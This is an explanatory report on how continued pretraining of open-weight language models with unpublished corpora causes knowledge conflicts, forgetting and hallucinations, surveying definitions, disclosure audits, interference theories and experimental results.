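# Knowledge Conflicts and Hallucination When a Language Model Is Trained Further on Data That Differs from Its Unpublished Pretraining Corpus

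## Continued pretraining when the original data is unpublished

A large language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. It learns most of its facts during pretraining, when its developer adjusts its numerical parameters, or weights, until it predicts a very large collection of text, the pretraining corpus, well. Continued pretraining (CPT), also called continual pretraining, resumes this training on new text. Many developers let anyone download the weights but keep the corpus private, so a team that trains such a model further cannot look up which facts in its new text the model has already learned, which are new to it, and which contradict what it learned. Training on new or contradictory facts can make a model answer wrongly, sometimes on questions it used to get right.

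Chen et al. (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, write the quantity that CPT minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} \log p_\theta\left(x_k^{(i)} \mid x_{<k}^{(i)}\right)$$

where θ stands for the weights, N for the number of new documents, N_i for the length of document i in tokens, and x_k for the k-th token, which the model predicts from all the tokens before it. The sum grows whenever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or to the old corpus. A sentence in the new documents makes its own words more probable whether it is right, wrong, familiar or at odds with a thousand earlier pages.

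Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows continued pretraining (CPT) and uses example prompts paired with the desired answers. SFT also puts facts into the weights. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, and by the end it answered about 95 per cent of the second group correctly. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on the further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, states that CPT determines what a model knows and instruction tuning controls how it responds, which is a useful distinction but too sharp. Experiments on SFT are therefore relevant to CPT, though the difference in format calls for some caution.

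### Why teams train a released model further

Teams most often continue pretraining a model to bring it up to date. A model starts to go out of date when its pretraining ends, and training a new one from scratch costs too much for almost everyone (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, 2026). Other teams want a model that specializes in one field. The developers of the medical model MedFound, for example, continued pretraining on biomedical literature and real clinical data (*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, 2026). Others want a model for another language. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) cites a Japanese model that researchers built by training Meta's Llama 2 further on a mixture of Japanese and English text, and which improved as they added data.

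These aims differ in how much old knowledge the model should keep. A team adding Japanese wants the model to keep all its English abilities. A team updating facts wants, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) puts it, to renew outdated facts while keeping those that time does not change, so it has to know which facts are outdated.

### Mismatch, conflict, forgetting and hallucination

In an invented example, Anna Berg ran a company called Norvik Freight for years, and the pretraining corpus probably included old web pages that name her. In March 2026 Tomas Lind replaced her, and the company announced the change in an internal memo. The team training the model also has a document about Kestrel Tooling, a small supplier that is absent from the public web and whose chief executive is Ines Duarte.

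Distribution mismatch is a difference between two corpora in topics, sources, style, dates or frequencies. The memo differs from web text in most of these ways, but so would a 2025 memo naming Berg, which contradicts nothing. A news article about Lind's appointment may look exactly like the web text in the corpus and still contradict it. Mismatch and contradiction are separate properties, so we can learn little about one by measuring the other.

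Duarte's position is a new fact, because the model could not state it before and it contradicts nothing the model had learned. Lind's is a contradictory fact, which some papers call "dissonant". Berg running Norvik in 2025 is compatible with Lind running it in 2026, but the two facts conflict when people ask who runs Norvik without giving a date, because the model has to produce one name.

If the trained model answers "Lind" to one phrasing of the question and "Berg" to another, its weights hold two incompatible answers, one from pretraining and one from later training. Researchers call this kind of knowledge conflict an intra-memory conflict. To produce such conflicts on purpose, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, wrote biographies of fictional people, gave 1,000 of them a second biography that differed in a single detail, such as the university, and continued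 the pretraining of four models on the result. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists intra-memory conflict alongside context-memory conflict, in which text in the prompt contradicts the weights, and inter-context conflict, in which passages in the prompt contradict one another. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give a real context-memory case close to Norvik's, in which the prompt names Matt Garman as head of Amazon Web Services from June 2024, while the model's memory has Andy Jassy. A team that put the Norvik memo in the prompt, instead of training on it, would face a context-memory conflict.

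Training a model on a fact that contradicts what it knows does not always leave a conflict. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on altered versions of facts, then asked about each in ten phrasings. For 37.2 per cent of the facts it had known, the model gave both the old and the altered answer, depending on the phrasing. Only these facts show a conflict. For another 29.1 per cent, the model gave only the altered answer, which is the overwriting the Norvik team hopes for. It gave only the old answer for 12.2 per cent and neither answer for 21.4 per cent, and this last group represents damage to the model's knowledge. One small model is weak evidence for the proportions, but it shows that all four outcomes can occur.

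Forgetting is the loss, through further training, of an answer or skill the model had before. If the model could name Norvik's home port before the training and cannot now, it has forgotten it. Öncel and colleagues measure forgetting as the share of questions that go from right to wrong, and acquisition as the share that go from wrong to right. Acquisition minus forgetting equals the change in accuracy, so average accuracy can stay steady even when the model forgets and acquires many answers.

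A hallucination, in the ordinary broad sense, is a false statement presented as fact, such as that Ines Duarte runs Norvik. It is an output, whereas a knowledge conflict is a state of the model's weights. A model may have a conflict and still answer correctly every time, or may invent a name without having any conflict.

### What different studies count as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything the input document did not support, even if it was true. The broad sense, a fluent falsehood about the world, is fairly recent. The paper proposes that every judgement that something is a hallucination depends on a chosen reference for what is true, how much of that reference is available to the model,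 and a rule for settling contradictions between sources.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and treats correctness about the world separately, as factuality. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but is not a hallucination under this definition. The definition is hard to apply to a model with an unpublished corpus, because outsiders cannot check its answers against the training data. *HalluLens* works around this problem by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which Bang and colleagues assume most developers include in their training data, and by asking about things that do not exist.

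Other definitions concern the model's behaviour. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, defines a hallucination rate as i/(p + i + a), where i counts wrong answers, p partly correct ones and a abstentions. The formula excludes correct answers, so a model can lower its rate by abstaining more often, without knowing any more facts. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that persist under every phrasing, because in the first case the right answer is still in the weights. Kaplan and colleagues use the narrowest definition, which counts only wrong answers to questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They acknowledge that this amounts to forgetting. Their definition excludes anything false the model makes up about Kestrel Tooling, because the model had no correct answers about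 it before fine-tuning.

If the model still replies that Anna Berg runs Norvik after the team has trained it on the memo, the verdicts differ even on that simple answer.

| What counts as a hallucination | Does "Anna Berg" count? |
|---|---|
| A false statement about the world | Yes, from March 2026 |
| An output inconsistent with the training data or prompt (Bang and colleagues) | No, if old web pages in the corpus support it and the prompt does not contradict it |
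| A wrong answer in place of a partial answer or an abstention (*AA-Omniscience*) | Yes |
| A wrong answer where the model was right before (Kaplan and colleagues) | No, because the model gave the same outdated name before |

### Open weights without open data

Downloading a model's weights lets a team run the model and train it further, but doesn't reveal what data it was trained on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source AI, notes that open-weight releases typically leave out the training code, the dataset, and details of the data's sources, cleaning and balance. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight families, and Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin as open source, with data and code included. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because the company publishes much, but not all, of their data.

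The original pretraining data is now usually unpublished. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to about 39 per cent in 2025. The sample includes image and speech models, and downloads are a rough proxy for use, but the fall is large. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the open-source definition requires. In the same report, 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used open models.

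The most detailed account of what developers do publish about pretraining is an audit from October 2026, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026). Islam and Zaman scored 41 model entries from 17 families against 24 yes-or-no indicators of pretraining disclosure from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 out of 24, with none above 10, and the 14 open-source entries averaged 16.07, with none below 14.

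| Requirement | Open-weight entries meeting it (of 27) | Open-source entries meeting it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | 23 | 14 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Shares of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Shares of each domain | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail for outsiders to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |

Developers readily report how much text they used but seldom say what it was. Disclosure also does not reliably improve with time. Across 24 comparisons between consecutive releases within a model family, the disclosure score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

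Meta's Llama models show how reduced disclosure makes it harder for a team to judge what a model was trained on. The report on Llama 1 gave seven named sources and their shares: CommonCrawl 67 per cent, C4 (a cleaned web crawl) 15, GitHub, Wikipedia and books 4.5 each, arXiv 2.5 and Stack Exchange 2. For Llama 2, Meta described only a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1 it gave broad categories, with half the mix "general knowledge" and the rest mathematics and reasoning, code, and multilingual text. The overall scores for the three models were 10, 6 and 8. The score rose for Llama 3.1 because Meta described data processing and hardware more fully, but the score for data acquisition fell from 2 to 1 to 0. A team could make a reasonable guess about whether Llama 1 had seen Norvik's Wikipedia page, but could not do the same for Llama 3.1 from the category "general knowledge".

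The audit's gap between the groups is partly a result of its method, because Islam and Zaman used the availability of data and code both to sort the models and to score them. ChatGPT drafted the coding and both authors checked every entry, but the second worked from existing records instead of scoring from scratch. The scoring was also strict. Llama 1 named seven sources and still did not earn the point for domain shares. A zero means that the documents fell short of the full requirement, though they may still contain some useful information. These doubts apply less to the result most relevant to further training, which is that none of the 27 open-weight entries came with enough information for an outsider to reconstruct the corpus.

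### What a closed corpus prevents

Four kinds of check need the text itself.

- Counting how often a fact appeared. With an open corpus, a team can search for passages that mention Berg and Norvik together and learn whether there are two or twenty thousand. Without it, the team can only question the model and infer.
- Comparing versions of a document. Öncel and colleagues trained on web crawls newer than each model's cut-off date. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses in them had never appeared in an earlier crawl; the rest were return visits to pages that might or might not have changed. With the old copy in hand, a team could mark the changed sentences. With a closed corpus it has only the date to go by, and sometimes not even that: Qwen's developers publish no cut-off, so Öncel and colleagues had to assume one.
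- Replaying the original text. Mixing old text into the new training data rehearses earlier knowledge, but a team without the corpus has to find substitutes. Some other safeguards run into the same obstacle. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, normally needs data from those tasks, and Kaplan and colleagues had to make do with a sample of facts the model already knew.
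- Tracing a wrong answer to its source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that does this for models with open data.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the tracing tool, which splits the model's output into tokens and, starting at each new word, looks up the longest exact match in an index of the whole corpus. The tool then trims matches that break a word and keeps only those that are not contained in a longer match. A match gives an investigator somewhere to start because it proves that the passage was in the training data, though not that the passage caused the answer.

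*HALoGEN* (2025) uses the same kind of corpus access to sort errors by whether the corpus contained the correct fact, a wrong or out-of-context version, or neither. If the model gives a false name for Norvik's chief executive, the remedy depends on which case applies, but the three look the same to anyone who can't inspect the corpus. Ai2, the non-profit institute behind the OLMo models, wrote in November 2026 that its open releases had let independent researchers find gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text, problems that would otherwise stay hidden.

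### Cause or concealment

A central open question is whether mismatch with the unpublished corpus itself causes false answers, or whether being unable to see the corpus only makes it harder to predict where they will arise. If unfamiliar text causes them, a team should make its data resemble the original corpus as closely as it can. If particular new or contradictory facts cause them, resemblance matters less, and the main problem is that the team can't check the corpus to find out which facts those are.

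Kaplan and colleagues' experiment supports the second answer. When they fine-tuned a model only on facts it already held, its accuracy on other facts it already held stayed at about 96 per cent. When they added new facts, accuracy peaked at 93 per cent and then fell by about 15 points. Both runs moved the model from ordinary text to short questions and answers, so the change of style did little harm by itself. However, the change was modest, and all the facts came from Wikipedia.

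Öncel and colleagues found little net loss after continued pretraining on newer web text, and five of their six models improved on questions about events before the cut-off. They attribute this mainly to the return visits, which replayed older content, so their new data was rather close to the old. Neither experiment isolates the harder case, where the new text is far from anything in the corpus, such as a new language or a firm's private records, and the new facts are held constant.

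## How new and contradictory facts disturb stored ones

A language model stores many facts in the same weights. Training on the Norvik memo changes weights that also help produce thousands of other answers, so it can alter the model's answers about firms the memo never mentions. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes that information. Researchers have several explanations of how further training damages facts in such a network. Most of their evidence comes from small models and from invented people or places, because experimenters can then be sure which facts are new.

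### Old and new frequencies

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, analysed a transformer simple enough to work out on paper. It has one layer, reads a prompt such as "Norvik Freight's chief executive is", and predicts a one-token answer. Each token s in the prompt lends some support, y, to each possible answer o. The model adds up this support, weighting each token by the attention z that it receives:

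$$\text{logit}(o) = \sum_{s} z_s\, y_{o,s}$$

A logit is a score that the model converts into a probability. Each training step then changes the support by

$$\Delta y_{o,s} = \eta\, z_s \left(\mathbf{1}[o \text{ is the answer}] - \hat{p}(o)\right)$$

where η is the learning rate, the indicator is 1 for the answer in the text and 0 for every other answer, and p̂(o) is the probability the model gave to o. Every "Lind" in the new text raises the support for Lind and lowers the support for Berg. These pushes balance only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text it is training on. The old text no longer pushes at all. If training runs long enough without replay, the model ends up with the statistics of the new corpus, and its earlier training affects only how fast it gets there.

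Suppose the team mixes old text back in, so that new text makes up a share α of the training data. The prediction then settles at a weighted mixture,

$$\Pr(o) = (1-\alpha)\, f_{\text{old}}(o) + \alpha\, f_{\text{new}}(o)$$

where f_old(o) is the share of old passages about the subject that give the answer o, and f_new(o) is the same share for the new passages. Take α = 0.9, with Berg in every old passage about Norvik's chief executive and Lind in every new one:

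$$\Pr(\text{Berg}) = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1, \qquad \Pr(\text{Lind}) = 0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$$

A model that always outputs its most probable answer gives "Lind" every time, while one that samples from its probabilities gives "Berg" about one time in ten. Without replay, α is 1 and Berg's probability falls to zero. The number of pages about Berg in the pretraining corpus, whether two or twenty thousand, doesn't affect the final result, because only the replayed text still counters the new data.

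The formula applies the same α to every subject, which is right only if the subject is equally common in the old and new text. If Norvik appears in 1 in 1,000 replayed documents but 1 in 100 new ones, Berg's weight is 0.1 × 0.001 and Lind's is 0.9 × 0.01, so Berg's probability drops to about 1 per cent.

Wang and colleagues taught two small multi-layer models, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, facts about 100,000 invented people and then continued training on 20,000 others. No new fact contradicted an old one, but without replay, the share of old answers that began with the right token fell from about 95 per cent to 9 per cent in Pythia and 25 per cent in Qwen. In the one-layer model, a token that never appears in the new text gets no update, so a loss like this would have to come from updates to tokens that the old and new biographies share, such as those in middle initials and sentence wording.

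The one-layer model has only one attention head, no feed-forward block and no information about word order, and it holds attention fixed while the support changes. Wang and colleagues argue that they could add several of these features without changing the main conclusions, but they acknowledge that the theory does not explain how several tokens combine into one concept. A real model probably represents "Norvik Freight" as more than the sum of its two words.

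The mixture also describes the end point of training, and most real runs stop well before it. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, show how much the length of the run can matter. They trained a model on facts about invented people, then continued its pretraining on questions and answers in which every birth year belonged to someone absent from the earlier data. After a short run, its accuracy on the birth years it had already learned was 56.0 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for a control trained further only on facts it had already learned. When they cut the batch size from 16 to 1, which produced many more updates from the same data, accuracy fell to 1.9 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for the control.

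*Memory vs. Context?* found that when a prompt contradicts a memorised answer, models keep the memorised answer more often if the subject is common in the training data, although the strength of the effect varies between models. This fits the idea that frequency strengthens a stored answer, but the competing answer was in the prompt, not the weights. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, both answers were in the weights. The model gave the altered answer for about two-thirds of the facts it had known and 55.6 per cent of those it had not, so already having an answer did little to stop it learning a new one. But the mixture includes only the old and new answers, and the model gave neither for about a fifth of the known facts, so something other than competition between the two must produce those errors.

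### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues explain such errors by the way a network packs its facts together. In their account, the model turns each subject x into a list of numbers k_x, called its key, and each answer y has an output vector u_y. One matrix W holds all the facts, and multiplying it by a key gives a score for each answer:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^{\top}, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

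Here f(x) is the stored answer for subject x. Multiplying W by Milan's key retrieves "Italy" strongly, because Milan's key matches itself. It also retrieves a little of the answer stored under every other key that points in a similar direction. These other answers leak in because the keys are not all at right angles to one another.

Fine-tuning on "Bergadena is in Greece", where Bergadena is an invented town, adds one more product to the same matrix. It changes the score of answer y for Milan by

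$$\delta_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u} \rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

where ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The first factor is largest for Greece, and the second measures how similar the two keys are. Suppose the keys have length 1 and the step raises Greece's score for Bergadena itself by 1. If the overlap between the keys is 0.6, the same step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.6. If the overlap is 0.05, it raises it by only 0.05. Milan is lost once Greece, or any other country, overtakes Italy.

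One such step rarely does that. With many new facts, some push Milan towards Greece and others towards Peru or Japan, and these pushes partly cancel. What remains grows roughly with the square root of their number. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of losing a stored fact h as

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle k_j, k_h \rangle^2$$

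where g is a decreasing function, m_h is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival before training, M is the number of new facts and d is the length of the keys. More new facts, greater overlap and a higher learning rate all make a loss more likely, and a bigger lead makes it less likely.

One experiment tested the role of overlap by fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion parameters on invented places and their countries. Some place names recombined pieces of real ones, as Bergadena does with Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand to a million facts. Replacing the real countries with invented names or random labels hardly changed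 the result. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with random identifiers.

They then made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place with pieces of an identifier, and trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind. Before any fine-tuning, the team measured the similarities below as cosines, which show how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

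| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The formula predicts the order correctly, but the amount of damage is harder to explain. Random identifiers did almost no harm, even when there were hundreds of thousands of them, although a similarity of 0.45 is far from zero. Kaplan and colleagues claim only to predict the order. Their derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during training, but they measured the keys of known places moving by about 5 per cent with random identifiers and about 11 per cent with name-like ones. Some of the damage may therefore come from changes in the keys, which the formula leaves out.

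Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly, which supports the role of the lead, m_h. It fell by about 13 points from its level before fine-tuning on facts the model had answered correctly every time, and by about 21 on facts it had got right only with some prompts. This pattern does not hold for facts the model had almost never got right. Training on familiar facts alone cut accuracy on those from about 16 per cent to below 5, while adding new facts left it near 14. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may make more obscure ones harder to reach.

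None of these experiments involved contradictory facts, but the formula extends to them easily. The old and new facts about Norvik share a subject, so their keys overlap almost completely, and training on the memo disturbs the stored fact about Berg more than any other. The team wants that change, but training also disturbs facts about other firms whose names the model represents in a similar way. Adding facts about Kestrel Tooling, a new name made of ordinary words, could likewise disturb facts about companies the model already knows, while adding facts about an internal part number would probably do less harm. Anyone with the weights can measure these overlaps, even if the corpus is closed.

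### Attention to the subject of the question

To answer a question about a person, a model has to use the tokens of that person's name. Dang and colleagues measured how much a model attends to those tokens when it begins its answer. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model facts about 2,000 invented people, set aside half of these people for testing, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the others. They then replaced some of the facts in the fine-tuning data with facts about people the model had not seen before. As the share of new facts rose, the model attended less to names and made more mistakes about the people it had already learned about. Both effects were stronger when all the fine-tuning examples for an attribute, such as university, were about new people.

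To test whether reduced attention to names causes the loss of accuracy, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that held the outputs of the attention layers close to their values before training. The model then lost much less accuracy on the attribute with the new facts and on ordinary questions drawn from Wikipedia data. On the Wikipedia questions, however, its attention to names fell even further than without the penalty. Dang and colleagues argue that training on familiar facts normally strengthens attention to names and that the penalty also blocks this benefit. In a model trained only on familiar facts, the penalty cut attention to names by 9.21 per cent and accuracy by 3.67 per cent. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the experiment does not isolate attention to names as the cause.

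When Kaplan and colleagues froze the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward blocks, accuracy on known facts ended at 78.2 per cent, almost the same as the 78.0 per cent they got from training everything. Further training can therefore damage stored facts without changing the attention weights. The model may still attend to different tokens, because its attention layers use the output of the feed-forward blocks below them. Weaker attention to the name could therefore be a result of interference as well as a cause of further errors.

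Dang and colleagues also asked how the damage spreads from one kind of question to another. They trained the model on new facts through one reasoning task, such as judging whether a person's birth year is odd, and tested it on versions of the task with different wording, a different meaning or both.

| Wording of the test question | Meaning | Token overlap with the training task | Drop in performance (per cent) |
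|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1.00 | 25.57 |
| Similar | Same | 0.97 | 18.80 |
| Similar | Different | 0.89 | 16.61 |
| Different | Same | 0.62 | 6.65 |
| Different | Different | 0.52 | 5.90 |

Asking whether the birth year is even, which reverses the original question's meaning but keeps nearly all its words, did far more damage than rephrasing the original question. This makes it less clear that the overlap is semantic, as Kaplan and colleagues describe it. Bergadena looks like a town's name and also shares pieces of spelling with the names of real towns, and their experiment does not separate these two kinds of similarity.

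Wording can also help the team. Wang and colleagues trained models on either one biography of each invented person or five with different phrasing. The models trained on five paid more attention to names and less to the surrounding template, and about 95 per cent of their answers to unseen phrasings began with the right token, compared with about 15 per cent for the models trained on one. If every document about Lind repeats the sentence in the memo, the model may tie his name to that sentence more than to Norvik.

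### Limited capacity and learning to answer regardless

Kaplan and colleagues' experiment provides strong evidence that limited capacity did not cause the loss they observed. If new facts displaced old ones because the network ran out of room, as some researchers suspect, the loss should grow with the number of new facts, whatever names their subjects have. But a million random identifiers, which also took up room, did little damage. Capacity could still matter in other cases, since the model may have been nowhere near its limit. Wang and colleagues cite earlier findings that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters, and that a model with too few parameters prioritizes the most frequent facts. A small model trained on a very large amount of new text could therefore run out of room, and would probably lose its rarest facts first.

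Another explanation, which Kaplan and colleagues trace partly to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher John Schulman, is that the model learns a habit of answering whether or not it has the knowledge, because fine-tuning data contains an answer to every question, including those the model cannot answer. If this habit caused the loss of known facts, random identifiers should have done as much harm as name-like places, since the model saw just as many unfamiliar questions in both cases, but they did less.

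Kaplan and colleagues' freezing experiment supports the same conclusion. When they trained only the attention weights on the usual mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the model learned just 1 per cent of the new facts and still got 93.1 per cent of the known ones right. The fully trained model was trained on the same unfamiliar questions, but its accuracy on known facts fell to 78.0 per cent. Across all the parts of the network they trained separately, accuracy on known facts fell further when the model had stored more of the new ones.

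This evidence covers only questions that the model used to answer correctly. The behavioural explanation is more plausible for questions it could never answer, such as who founded Kestrel Tooling. Dang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kang and others in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the unfamiliar examples in their training data. Interference could therefore make a model forget Milan, while the habit of answering leads it to invent a founder for Kestrel. The habit may be weaker after continued pretraining on plain documents, because most documents do not pair a question with an answer, but none of these experiments compares the two formats.

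### Hidden or erased

A model can still store a fact that it fails to recall. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a transformer learned two separate sets of invented facts and then trained on new facts alone. Its recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as it continued training on the same new facts, and later declined more slowly. The model never saw the old facts again, so its weights must have held them throughout the collapse. According to the paper, training first shifts the internal representations of all the old facts together, which hides them, and normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network, undoes the shift once the model has learned the new facts. In a pretrained language model, recall recovered only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers.

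This does not fit neatly with the interference account. Kaplan and colleagues found that the keys of known places changed position relative to one another, instead of all moving in the same direction. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, new facts that overlapped with only one of the two old sets left that set mostly intact, while recall of the other set collapsed and then recovered. If overlapping keys did all the damage, we would expect the reverse. A temporary shift of everything could come early in training and local interference could build up later, which would fit the slow decline after the recovery. No experiment has tested the two together. Kaplan and colleagues also allow that interference may block the route to a fact without erasing it.

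### Where contradictory facts meet in the network

If the old answer can survive, the weights may store both Berg and Lind, and some part of the network must determine which name the model outputs. Pham and colleagues looked for that part by comparing models trained on conflicting biographies with copies trained on only one version of each biography.

The first analysis used the logit lens, which converts the network's intermediate state at each layer into a prediction, as though the network stopped there. In GPT-2 XL, whose layers run from 0 to 47, predictions of the next word grew steadily more certain through the middle layers, both with and without a conflict. From about layer 40, predictions without a conflict became almost certain, while those with a conflict grew less certain as probability moved to competing words. The other three models showed the same pattern in their final layers.

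To test whether these layers affect the answer or merely reflect it, Pham and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer in the conflicted model with the corresponding output from the model without the conflict. They counted how often this switched the answer to the other biography's version. In every model, the most effective layer to replace was near the end. Replacing its output switched 21 to 67 per cent of answers about invented people, and 14 to 43 per cent in a second test with passages about real subjects.

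The researchers gained finer control by adjusting individual attention heads. For each question, they picked the 30 heads that contributed most to the answer they wanted, ran the model once to record those heads' outputs, and ran it again with the outputs amplified fivefold. This switched 84 to 99 per cent of the answers about invented people and 48 to 78 per cent of those about real subjects. Heads that favoured only one of the two answers were less common for real subjects, averaging 5 to 11 per question depending on the model, compared with 7 to 14 for invented people. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to the uncontrolled ways in which real names and answers occur in the pretraining data. A conflict constructed for an experiment may therefore be easier to fix than the one between Berg and Lind.

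Pham and colleagues found little sign of a single mechanism that handles all conflicts. Heads that ranked among the top contributors for at least half of the questions switched at most 52 per cent of answers about invented people and 29 per cent about real subjects. They suggest that separate sets of components retrieve the two answers and that the prompt determines which set responds more strongly. This would explain why rephrasing a question can change the answer from Lind to Berg. A more sensitive search might still find a shared mechanism.

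Their results are better evidence of how a model selects between two facts than of where it stores them, because they intervened only on attention heads and left the feed-forward blocks largely unexamined. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, a model learned 94 per cent of the new facts when only its feed-forward blocks could change, and 1 per cent when only its attention weights could. The feed-forward blocks may therefore store both names, while attention heads in the last few layers determine which one the model produces.

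## How much damage experiments have found

Experiments on further training have found effects ranging from the loss of about two-fifths of the facts a model knew best to a slight gain in knowledge. The largest losses occur when researchers repeatedly train a model on isolated facts that are new to it or contradict what it has learned. Continued pretraining on new web pages does much less harm in some experiments, although researchers disagree about how reliably models learn from it.

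### New facts

The finding that training on new facts can cause wrong answers comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They sorted questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into those that PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, could answer at least sometimes and those it never could. They then fine-tuned the model separately on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, for up to 50 passes through the data. They measured hallucination by the model's accuracy on separate questions whose answers it could only know from pretraining.

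The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Unknown facts did almost no harm up to that point, and removing them from the data hardly changed the result. With further training, a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5 per cent overall accuracy at the peak to 25.8 per cent at epoch 50. On facts it had reliably known, its accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. A model trained only on reliably known facts went from 98.7 to 98.4 per cent on the same test.

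Gekhman and colleagues summarised all their runs with a linear regression that explains 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and the two N's are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown and the model learns all of them, the last term subtracts about 4.2 points from its accuracy. Measured accuracy with such a set fell by the same amount, from 43.0 per cent at its peak to 38.8 at the end of training.

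Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where unknown places are could make the model less accurate about who founded a company. The coefficient for unknown facts was closer to zero on these questions, at −3.0. In another run, the researchers replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer roughly two-fifths of the test questions, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8 per cent however long it trained. All these results come from one model and from short questions with short answers.

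Dang and colleagues varied which kinds of fact were new to the model. Their invented people had four attributes: birth year, death year, university and degree subject. For one attribute at a time, they fine-tuned their small Qwen model only on people it had never seen, and used familiar examples for the other three. Accuracy on that attribute for people the model already knew always fell by more than half, for example from 44.2 to 17.9 per cent for universities. Accuracy on the other attributes fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

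Even a few new people severely reduced accuracy when the data contained no familiar examples of the attribute. When the familiar examples stayed in, accuracy declined slowly until new people dominated the data. A team is in the first, worse situation if its documents name chief executives only at companies the model has not seen, such as Kestrel Tooling. However, the familiar examples also train the model on the attribute, so the comparison does not show how much of the damage came from losing that training and how much came from the new facts. The pattern was the same but milder with real facts from Wikidata, where accuracy dropped by about 37 per cent on the kind of fact that was new.

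The same researchers repeated the test with CPT. The table shows percentage accuracy on people the model had already learned about. The control runs used only familiar training data.

| Attribute with only new people | Short run: control | Short run: new facts | Ten times the data: control | Ten times the data: new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 65.5 | 56.0 | 81.7 | 13.0 |
| Death year | 71.5 | 68.4 | 84.3 | 19.1 |
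| Major | 42.9 | 36.8 | 54.5 | 1.3 |
| University | 43.0 | 42.6 | 66.4 | 1.4 |

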